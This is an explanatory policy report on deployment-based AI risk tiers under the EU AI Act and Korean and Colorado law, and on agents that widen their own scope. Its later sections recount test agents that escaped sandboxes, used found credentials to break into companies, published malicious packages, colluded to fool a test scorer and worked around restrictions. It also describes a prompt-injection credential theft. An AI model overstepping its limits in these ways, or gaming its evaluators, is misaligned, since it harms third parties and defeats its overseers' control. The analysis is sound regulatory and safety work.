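# Can deployment-based risk tiers govern AI systems that widen their own scope?

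## What are deployment-based risk tiers, and when does a system widen its own scope?

A deployment-based risk tier sets the regulatory duties for an AI system based on what the system is for and where it is used. Software that recommends films carries few duties or none, but much the same software carries many, from technical documentation to human oversight, when an employer uses it to sort job applications. The European Union, South Korea and Colorado have built AI laws on this idea. These laws depend on a description of the system's use, but AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks over many steps, can end up doing things outside that description.

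The approach comes from product-safety law. Under the EU's rules for lifts, toys or machinery, a manufacturer says what the product is for, works out the hazards of that use, and shows before sale that the product meets essential requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces the EU AI Act to the same model, with some outright bans and, for the rest, a "conformity assessment" to show in advance that a system meets the requirements for its tier.

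Legislators had a good reason to regulate AI by its use. A language model that summarizes long texts does little harm when it works on a company newsletter, but a great deal when it garbles an asylum seeker's testimony. A single rule for the technology would be either too strict for the newsletter or too lax for the asylum hearing, whereas a rule for each use can place the heavier duties where people can get hurt. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason. The EU's legislators chose a technology-neutral definition of AI so that they would not have to rewrite it each time the architecture changed. The paper's survey of agent types shows that agents with the same architecture can fall under very different rules. The great majority are language models that call software tools. Yet a customer-service agent is mainly subject to transparency duties toward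 its users, while a recruitment agent that ranks candidates is subject to the full set of high-risk duties, as is a customer-service agent that feeds into credit or insurance decisions.

### The laws that work this way

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and has four risk levels, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) sets out article by article. Article 5 prohibits certain practices. Article 6 defines high-risk systems: regulated products and their safety components, and systems whose intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as access to education or the administration of justice. "Intended purpose" is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, while the deployer uses it under its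 own authority. Limited-risk systems have mostly transparency duties, under Article 50, and minimal-risk systems have none. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply to high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that legislators have postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and those rules do not use the four levels.

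South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and places most of its duties on "high-impact" AI. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry in charge is generally holding back investigations and fines for at least the first year. A system counts as high-impact if it falls in a listed field and its risk is serious enough. The list ends with a clause that lets the government add fields by decree, according to CSET's English translation of the statute, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. Companies have found the test hard to apply. At a seminar in Seoul in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that loan screening is plainly on the list but that nobody can say with confidence whether insurance pricing or automated investing is (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서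 혼선*). A bank that builds its own loan-screening tool might argue that the Act does not apply to it, because it provides customers with loans, not AI.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates tools that "materially influence" "consequential decisions" about people in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI law, which was never implemented, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a court challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay that date, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the same date. California's rules on "significant decisions" start the same day but cover only tools that substantially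 replace human decision-making.

The EU and Colorado differ in a way that matters a good deal for agents. The EU's list of sensitive uses applies according to the purpose the provider has stated. In Colorado, a deployer's duties depend on how the tool actually affects a decision, while a developer's duties depend on the use it marketed or contracted for.

### Three assumptions

Deployment-based risk tiers depend on three assumptions: the provider knows the use before release, the use stays stable afterwards, and only people change it.

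Without the first, there is nothing to assess, since a provider cannot check a system for bias in hiring unless it knows that the system will be used for hiring. The second keeps an assessment valid over time, because a certificate earned in March is of little use in September if the system is doing other work by then. The third keeps someone accountable. Colorado's legislators included it when they defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a "deliberate change" to a tool that materially alters its intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. A change that no one made deliberately does not fit that definition.

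Gardhouse and colleagues read the EU AI Act as reflecting three similar assumptions that its legislators tacitly made: that a system has clear bounds at deployment, that its risk profile stays fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided among people in well-defined roles. They think these assumptions are workable for conventional AI but "brittle" for agents. The assumption about roles depends on only people changing how a system is used. If that is true, every new use involves someone whose job was to think about it.

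Defenders of use-based tiers can fairly reply that the assumptions concern a system's *use*, which can stay the same while its behaviour changes. The EU's legislators expected some change, since their definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment". A credit-scoring model that learns to weigh income differently is still scoring credit, so its tier still fits. This reasoning works well for systems whose outputs all go to one place, but less well for a system that chooses its own next step and therefore where its output goes. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) describe the same difficulty with personal data in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*. An agent that keeps taking in new information as it works has no single "original purpose" against which to judge its later processing.

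### What an agent is, and three kinds of scope

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps toward a goal, using tools that act on other systems. The EU AI Act does not define the term, though Nannini and colleagues argue that agents meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. They list five features of an agent: it breaks a goal into sub-tasks; calls outside tools such as databases, browsers or code interpreters; carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one; changes things outside itself, by sending an email or writing a file; and adjusts its plan based on the results.

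This runs as a loop. The language model writes a request, such as one for all messages about a certain meeting. Ordinary software around the model checks whether the agent's account has permission and, if so, carries out the request and returns the result. The model then writes its next request based on that result. The last of the five features matters most here. When a request fails, the agent may retry, escalate to a person, or look for a workaround, which may be one that nobody had considered.

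For example, a company licenses an office agent to summarise meetings and send the summaries to the people who attended. An administrator connects it to staff mail, so that it can read invitations and send its notes, and to the shared files, so that it can find the slides. Summarising meetings is on nobody's list of sensitive uses. Colorado's statute also has an exemption that fits this agent fairly well, for a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review in administrative work. The word "solely" is important because a tool that also does other things may fall outside the exemption.

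The agent's *assigned scope* is the set of tasks and means that the people responsible have authorised. The office agent's assigned scope is to summarise meetings and circulate the results, using mail and files to do so. Assigned scope tends to be vague. It may consist of a line in a contract, a paragraph of instructions to the model and much that everyone thought too obvious to write down. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports on a South Korean bill of June 2026 that would require operators to set an agent's range of authority in advance and manage the risks of its connections to outside systems.

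*Granted access* is the set of tools, accounts and data that the agent's technical permissions let it use. It is nearly always wider than the assigned scope, even before the agent acts, because permissions are coarse. For example, an account that can email a summary to six colleagues can usually email anything to anyone.

*Reachable scope* is everything the agent could get to with its present capability, including access that nobody granted. Suppose the shared files contain an old set-up note with a password for the payroll system. A weak model passes over it, but a stronger one recognises the password, works out which system it opens and logs in. The reachable scope grew because the model got better, even though the administrator changed no permissions. An administrator can print a list of the agent's granted access, but has to find out what the model can do to know its reachable scope.

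*Scope expansion*, or overreach for short, is an agent's own action that takes it beyond its assigned scope.

### Five ways for a use to grow

A system can end up doing more than its description allowed in at least five ways, and only three of them are scope expansion.

| What happens | With the office agent | Scope expansion? |
|---|---|---|
| A deployer changes the purpose | Personnel managers decide to use its interview summaries to score applicants | No |
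| A user asks for more | An employee tells it to draft a reply to a client | No |
| The agent combines granted tools in an unforeseen way | Asked to summarise job interviews, it searches mail for references and adds a ranking of the applicants | Yes |
| The agent obtains access nobody granted | It finds the payroll password and logs in to check a figure someone mentioned | Yes |
| The agent gains influence over people or resources | It begins to send out deadlines after meetings, and staff start to plan their work around them | Yes |

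When managers repurpose the summaries, or an employee asks for a draft, a person has widened the use, so the assumption that only people do so is correct. Whether or not the law handles the change well, there is someone to whom it can apply. If the employee had no authority to make the request (for example, to have the agent search a manager's mail), the fault lies with the employee and with whoever let the agent accept such requests.

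The ranking of applicants is harder to spot because the agent was allowed to open the mail and read the files, so no permission check fails. This case also undermines the tier most. Recruitment is a high-risk use in the EU, and Nannini and colleagues include the ranking of candidates in it. But classification depends on the provider's stated purpose, which was meeting summaries, so the office agent would keep its low tier even while doing high-risk work. Colorado's law excludes the use of a tool to summarise information for human review, but only if the system produces no score, ranking or recommendation that materially influences the outcome. If a manager relied on the ranking, the company would fall under the statute. It would then have to notify the applicant *before* the tool influenced the decision, which it could hardly do for a ranking it never planned.

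The payroll login is a far worse security breach than the ranking. But checking a figure in a payroll system is not obviously a listed use under any of these laws, so the agent's tier may well stay the same. An agent can leave its assigned scope without outgrowing its tier, and the reverse can also happen, so a regulator who watches only for break-ins will miss the ranking.

An agent's influence can grow without crossing a technical boundary. Logs don't record when colleagues began to treat the agent's deadlines as binding, and the messages that led them to do so were of a kind the agent could already send. Whether this counts as scope expansion depends on who caused it. If a manager announces that staff should follow the agent's deadlines, the deployer has changed the system's purpose. But if the agent began issuing deadlines unprompted and people complied, the agent expanded its own scope,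 even though human habit contributed to the change.

What counts as overreach depends on how broadly the people responsible defined the assigned scope. If the company had told the office agent to "handle whatever comes out of the meetings", the deadlines would have been part of its job, and perhaps the ranking too. With a broader instruction, fewer actions count as overreach, but the same actions can do just as much harm.

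### Misuse, malfunction and hijacking

Agents can also go wrong through misuse and malfunction, which call for different remedies than scope expansion does. *Misuse* occurs when someone directs an agent toward a harmful end and the agent complies. *Malfunction* occurs when an agent performs poorly within its assigned scope. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who pressed for them. The business lost money, but Claude stayed within its assigned scope of stocking items and setting prices.

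*Hijacking* most resembles overreach. An outsider plants instructions where the agent will read them, and the agent acts on them. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an attack in which hidden text on a web page led a browsing agent to send its user's login details to an external server. That agent left its assigned scope because an attacker directed it to, whereas an overreaching agent does so in pursuit of its own task, without an attacker. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so an office agent that opened the payroll system out of something like excessive thoroughness would still be overreaching.

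These categories will be harder to tell apart in an investigation than on paper. At the Seoul seminar that 김 reported on, Jeong Jun-hwa of South Korea's National Assembly Research Service observed that an agent takes many steps very quickly, which makes it hard to work out afterwards where things went wrong. Jeong wants companies to keep records good enough to reconstruct the sequence. Without them, a hijacked agent and an overreaching one can leave the same evidence, such as an email that should not have been sent.

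### The level that a standard keeps for such systems

At least one technical standard already has a category for systems that widen their own scope, at least in a strong form. ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI (ISO/IEC, 2022), grades systems by their degree of automation. Its top level, in the wording Nannini and colleagues quote, is for a system capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or its goals" without outside intervention, control or oversight. In a footnote, they equate their own term "full autonomy" with the fifth level and warn against confusing it with this further ability, which they assign to "the domain of science fiction".

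Read strictly, the remark is defensible. An *intended* domain of use depends on someone's intentions, and the office agent in the payroll system has changed neither the provider's documentation nor its own goal, which is still to produce an accurate summary. Nannini and colleagues also accept that agents can change once they are on the market. Much of their paper concerns "behavioral drift" in running systems, and they conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

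But an agent can overreach at autonomy levels far below the standard's top level. It can keep its goal and official purpose and still use means that no one authorised. For the applicant it has just ranked fourth, it makes little practical difference whether the agent changed its purpose or only its means. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite a real case from February 2026, in which an agent whose software contribution had been rejected wrote and published an attack on the volunteer who rejected it.

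## How does the EU AI Act classify an agent that can do many jobs?

The EU AI Act has no separate tier for agents. Before releasing an agent, its provider puts it through the same test as any other software. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* lists the steps in order. The provider first works out whether the product is an AI system and what its intended purpose is. It then checks whether the product is a regulated product or a safety component of one. Finally, it checks whether the purpose is on the Act's list of sensitive uses and, if so, whether an exemption applies. National market surveillance authorities can review the classification.

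Most of the detail on these steps comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* invited comments until 23 July. The Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version since, because its checklist still refers readers to the draft, and Uuk (2026) does not include one among the developments listed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November. Even final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still treats the draft as a strong sign of the approach national authorities will take.

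The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components. These dates are sixteen and twelve months later, respectively, than the legislators first planned. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A high-risk system that was on the market before the cut-off date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly.

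### An agent is an AI system, and usually a general-purpose one

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The office agent, which writes summaries and sends emails, seems to fit easily. One could object that sending an email is an action, whereas the definition's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, answer that the examples are not exhaustive and that an agent's actions are based on text or numbers the model has already produced. A language model alone would not meet the definition, since it needs at least an interface to count as a system.

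The European Commission is a little more cautious. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and constitute an AI system, and that the Commission can hardly be more precise about a term with no legal definition. It calls the Commission's views on agents "only preliminary". MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reported that the Commission's early statements had led to questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. A finished product that a company can buy and connect to its mail almost certainly qualifies.

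Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, and that its transparency rules for generative AI also apply (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). A general-purpose AI system builds on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. Hacker and Holweg point out that this definition depends on what the system *can* do, so an agent still qualifies if its customer restricts it to a few tasks. The office agent is therefore probably a general-purpose AI system, even though its provider sells it for one job.

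But this label has few consequences, because the Act's extra duties for general-purpose AI fall on the provider of the underlying *model*, and a general-purpose *system* goes through the same tiers as any other system. Virkkunen answered that the Act covers agents but did not settle which tier they belong to. The provider has to determine the tier from the agent's intended purpose.

### The purpose that the provider states

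Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, and the provider supplies every document that counts as evidence of it. For the office agent, those documents describe a product that summarises meetings and circulates the summaries.

Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that one could expect from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A clear example would be a personnel manager giving the office agent interview recordings and asking for a shortlist. Providers of high-risk systems have to plan for such misuse, but the possibility of misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk.

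An agent that draws up a shortlist without being asked fits neither definition well, because the provider never intended the shortlist and nobody misused the agent. A lawyer could perhaps argue that the agent's searches of the mail server are an "interaction with other systems", but that would only make the shortlist foreseeable misuse, which would not change the agent's risk tier.

Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines covers products that can do many jobs. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will deem the intended purpose to include those uses, which makes the system high-risk. This applies especially to uses that are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. Ruling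 out recruitment in the terms of service, for example, will not help a provider whose examples or marketing encourage that use.

Hacker and Holweg had reached the opposite view a month earlier. They argue that a system is high-risk only if its provider directs it specifically at a high-risk use. Their main evidence is Article 25(1)(c), under which a customer who redirects a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. They reason that this clause would be pointless if every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start.

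The argument does not quite apply to paragraph 12. A provider who properly excludes high-risk uses stays out of the high-risk tier, and Article 25 covers the customer who ignores the exclusion. Hacker and Holweg have a better argument from older product law. For medical devices, the Court of Justice has held that the manufacturer's stated purpose decides whether the rules apply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took the same view of products with both medical and other uses, provided that the stated purpose is unambiguous and not arbitrary, and that a non-medical use is plausible. A court that applied this reasoning to agents might decide that a provider who doesn't mention recruitment has not *intended* it. A court might also decline to apply it, because the medical-device directive in those cases had no concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the AI Act does.

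### Regulated products, listed uses and the exemption

Article 6(1) covers AI systems in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery or medical devices. The AI system must be such a product, or have the intended purpose of serving as a safety component of one. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the example of an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. The office agent clearly falls outside this category.

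Article 6(2) refers to Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within these areas, only the specific uses that the annex spells out are high-risk. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add to it by a formal legal act, but an authority that finds a worrying new use cannot treat it as already listed.

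The European Commission writes in paragraph 70 that the intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" at this step. A provider cannot lower the tier by promising that a person will review the output. According to paragraph 77, a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose does not include a listed use. The Commission notes two exceptions, the entries on remote biometric identification and on emergency calls, which lack the words "intended to be used". The provider has to make this assessment before placing the system on the market or putting it into service, according to paragraph 78. The system does not have to be in use for the high-risk duties to apply.

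This timing means that a hospital or an employer does not have to wait for someone to get hurt before the duties begin. It also limits the assessment to what the provider knew and wrote down before the agent had done any work for a customer.

Summarising meetings is not on the list, so the office agent is not high-risk. It may still be subject to transparency duties, which have applied since August 2026. If staff can chat with the agent, its provider must make sure they know it is an AI system, unless that is obvious. An emailed summary probably does not trigger this duty, because on Hacker and Holweg's reading the recipient is not interacting directly with the system. The provider may separately have to mark the text as AI-generated in a machine-readable form.

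The last step is an exemption in Article 6(3) for systems whose purpose is on the list but which do not materially influence a decision. A provider can use it if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already done, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Meeting one condition is enough, with no further assessment of the remaining risk. The European Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly, and no system that profiles people can qualify.

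Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The office agent's provider has neither duty because the agent's purpose was not on the list. The provider does not have to explain why the agent is not high-risk, and an authority that searched the database would find no entry for it, whatever the agent went on to do.

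### The same software for job applicants, and for any task

Suppose the provider sells the same software to personnel departments as a tool for screening job applicants. This use falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers recruitment and selection. The exemption might apply if the software only sorted applications into folders by vacancy. The European Commission accepts a similar example, in which software sorts school applications by grade without assessing the applicants. But scoring or ranking people is not a narrow procedural task, because it involves a value judgement. It is also profiling, because it uses personal data to evaluate matters such as their likely performance at work. The screening tool is therefore high-risk, and its provider will have to meet the full set of requirements from December 2027.

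A provider who wanted to avoid this might divide the product into several agents. One could extract data from CVs, another compare the data with the job description, and a third write a neutral-looking note for the recruiter. Each agent on its own might pass for a clerical aid. To prevent this, the Commission says in paragraph 75 of the draft that it treats several AI systems as one when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It explicitly extends this principle to agents that coordinate through linked actions. A component can still qualify for the exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision.

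If the provider's website offers the agent "for any task" and mentions no limits, the agent is high-risk under paragraph 12 from the day of its release, even if no customer ever uses it for recruitment or credit scoring. On Hacker and Holweg's reading, it becomes high-risk only when a customer gives it such a job. Until the Court of Justice rules, the provider cannot be certain which reading is correct, though it would be unwise to assume that the Commission is wrong.

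The provider could accept the high-risk tier and try to comply. That would be difficult, because many of the requirements depend on knowing how the system will be used. Hacker and Holweg cite Article 10, which requires training and test data to be relevant and representative. A provider can check this for a screening tool, but it is hard to see what data would be representative of every possible task. The provider could instead exclude the listed uses consistently in its instructions, contracts, usage policy and advertising. This would take some drafting and lose some customers, but it seems easier than complying, so many providers will presumably choose it.

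### Where capability comes in

The three products run on the same model and could have the same tools and permissions. One is outside the high-risk tier, one is inside it, and the third is inside unless its provider rewrites the sales material. The software's capabilities matter only in paragraph 12, where they help to show which high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

Capability can matter there, because more of the uses in Annex III become feasible as models improve, and a provider who states no limits becomes responsible for more of them. Nobody would expect an employer to screen applicants with a model that lost track of a document after two pages, even if the provider advertised it for any task. But if the provider consistently excludes the Annex III uses, improved capability doesn't have this effect, however capable the model is.

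Gardhouse and colleagues read the draft as giving capability somewhat more weight than its wording does. In their summary, a disclaimer alone fails if the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable given the system's capabilities. The draft's wording is narrower, rejecting a disclaimer where the provider's presentation, examples or product positioning "effectively provides for or promotes" the excluded use. Under that wording, the provider of a very capable agent appears able to rely on its disclaimer if it rules out recruitment everywhere and neither promotes nor hints at it.

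Abilities that do not correspond to a listed use have no effect on the tier. Hacker and Holweg describe a coding agent that writes, tests and deploys security updates on laptops and tablets around the world. A mistake could affect a vast number of machines, yet Hacker and Holweg find no category for the agent in either annex. An agent's skill at finding passwords or getting around a restriction does not affect its tier either, though some of these abilities matter for the separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

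### Predictable for providers, and dependent on them

There is a good case for this design. A provider can determine the tier from documents it controls before spending money on a launch, and the classification is the same in every member state. The design also limits the burden. In *Parliamentary question*, a written answer for the Commission, Virkkunen emphasised that the vast majority of AI systems escape the Act's main obligations. If the law classified agents by capability alone, a tool for meeting notes would carry the same duties as a recruitment tool running on the same model, and small companies would have good reason to use weaker models for harmless work.

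The test is also harder to cheat than one might expect, given that providers apply it themselves. Under the draft, a provider cannot escape a classification by splitting up the system, adding a human reviewer or hiding a disclaimer in the terms of service. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to get around the rules, it can demand corrections and impose penalties.

The classification depends heavily on the provider's own description of the agent, which is an obvious weakness. Gardhouse and colleagues note that, before the draft, it was unsettled whether authorities could consider how customers actually use an agent as well as its stated purpose. They worry that agents with a large effect on people could fall outside the core duties, because it is hard to determine in advance how a general-purpose agent will be used. Paragraph 12 reduces this problem for agents that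 providers advertise broadly, but it does little about agents that have a narrow description and a powerful model.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and calls the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose its "foundational flaw", because agents generate new paths, which nobody programmed, to an objective. That is too sweeping, since a recruitment agent that finds an unusual way to compare applicants is still comparing applicants, and the high-risk tier still fits. The criticism does hold when the new path takes the agent into a listed use outside its stated job, as when the office agent adds a ranking to its interview summaries.

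The draft's safeguards do not help much with such cases, because they target providers who misdescribe their products, and the office agent's provider described its product truthfully. The rule on linked agents applies only where the linked actions together serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. For example, the office agent might pass its ranking to a separate scheduling agent, which then invites the top three applicants to a second interview. Together the two agents would have carried out a round of recruitment that neither provider intended, using products that were not high-risk when they went on sale.

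Providers can do something about this before release. Nannini and colleagues advise them to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An inventory for the office agent would show that it can read all incoming staff mail, including job applications. The provider might then block the agent from recruitment folders, or at least warn customers about them. But the inventory would list only the access the agent had been granted. It would not include the payroll system, because nobody knew that the password was in the shared files.

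## What have agents done outside their assigned roles?

The office agent that logs in to payroll with an old password is invented, but in July 2026 real agents did much the same on a far larger scale. Agents that OpenAI was testing found login details that people had left exposed online and used them to break into another company. Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, have since reported cases of their own. Most of what outsiders know comes from the developers, so the public record depends on what they looked for and chose to publish.

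### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The agents' assignment was ExploitGym, 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a given piece of software. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without direct internet access. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. Others ran on a research prototype of about the same size. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The prototype caused most of the damage, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

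OpenAI had turned off several safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work were not running, and OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that the models had "reduced cyber refusals". The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that come with OpenAI's products.

On 8 July agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their tasks. Two days later one agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July the agents gained access to Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine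 and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other services. On 19 July agents also gained deep access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators, who work for the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, also found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway, mainly to learn how the test's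 automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigation lasted only six days and dealt mostly with the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact what it did not want to make public, although the investigators say they marked the redactions that mattered.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and on 16 July it disclosed a break-in by an AI agent of unknown origin. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity on its internal systems led OpenAI to the ExploitGym runs. The next day it compared credentials with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI went public on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems had begun, and credited its own security team with discovering the activity. This accurately describes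 the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its systems by then.

OpenAI had also missed several earlier chances to stop the agents. During training in May, agents that could not reach the files they needed for their tasks began leaving notes for one another. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed both at around that time. Staff traced a monitoring alert from 27 June to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff took the package service offline after finding that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

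### Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in each incident, Claude was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. Claude had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But it did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that had built the exercises. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that come with released products.

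Claude Opus 4.7 was given a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, Claude eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

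Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. To do this, it needed an email account and, for a while, a phone number, which it tried to find money to buy. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner leaked its credentials, which Claude used to get into the company's live database.

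The third model, an internal research model, could not reach its assigned target either. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it inferred that the machine was real because it had no connection with the exercise. Anthropic at first found this somewhat reassuring. But when it later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the original decision to stop may have been luck.

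Nobody noticed the three incidents when they happened. The earliest was in April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected nothing. In August, while collecting records for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. One of them recorded a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

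Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that the search had found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. Recovering the known cases is reassuring, but the search could have missed kinds of incidents it was not designed to detect. The January incident also went unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic keeps its transcripts and has the resources to review millions of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that a duty to report incidents begins only once a company knows that something has happened.

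Meta reported a similar case, in which Irregular had wrongly allowed a Meta model onto the internet during a test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic's July cases involved the same misconfiguration. Irregular says it has fixed the problem and is working on new standards for safe testing. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

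### Government websites and a dormant wiki

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

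*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

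Outsiders found some of OpenAI's cases before the company published them. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts that agents had left on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI had known for weeks, and Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes its explanation that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced the agents to 12 more websites. A public log at Vanderbilt University recorded some of the activity. Agents there had requested one news page tens of thousands of times, which exposed a user's access key.

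### How many cases has OpenAI had?

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Four were new that week and involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four "critical", although it had taken months to discover or disclose them. Six others had come out on 16 September, the first under the company's new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues at the time (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The other nine cases must have come out between those two dates or in the summer's disclosures.

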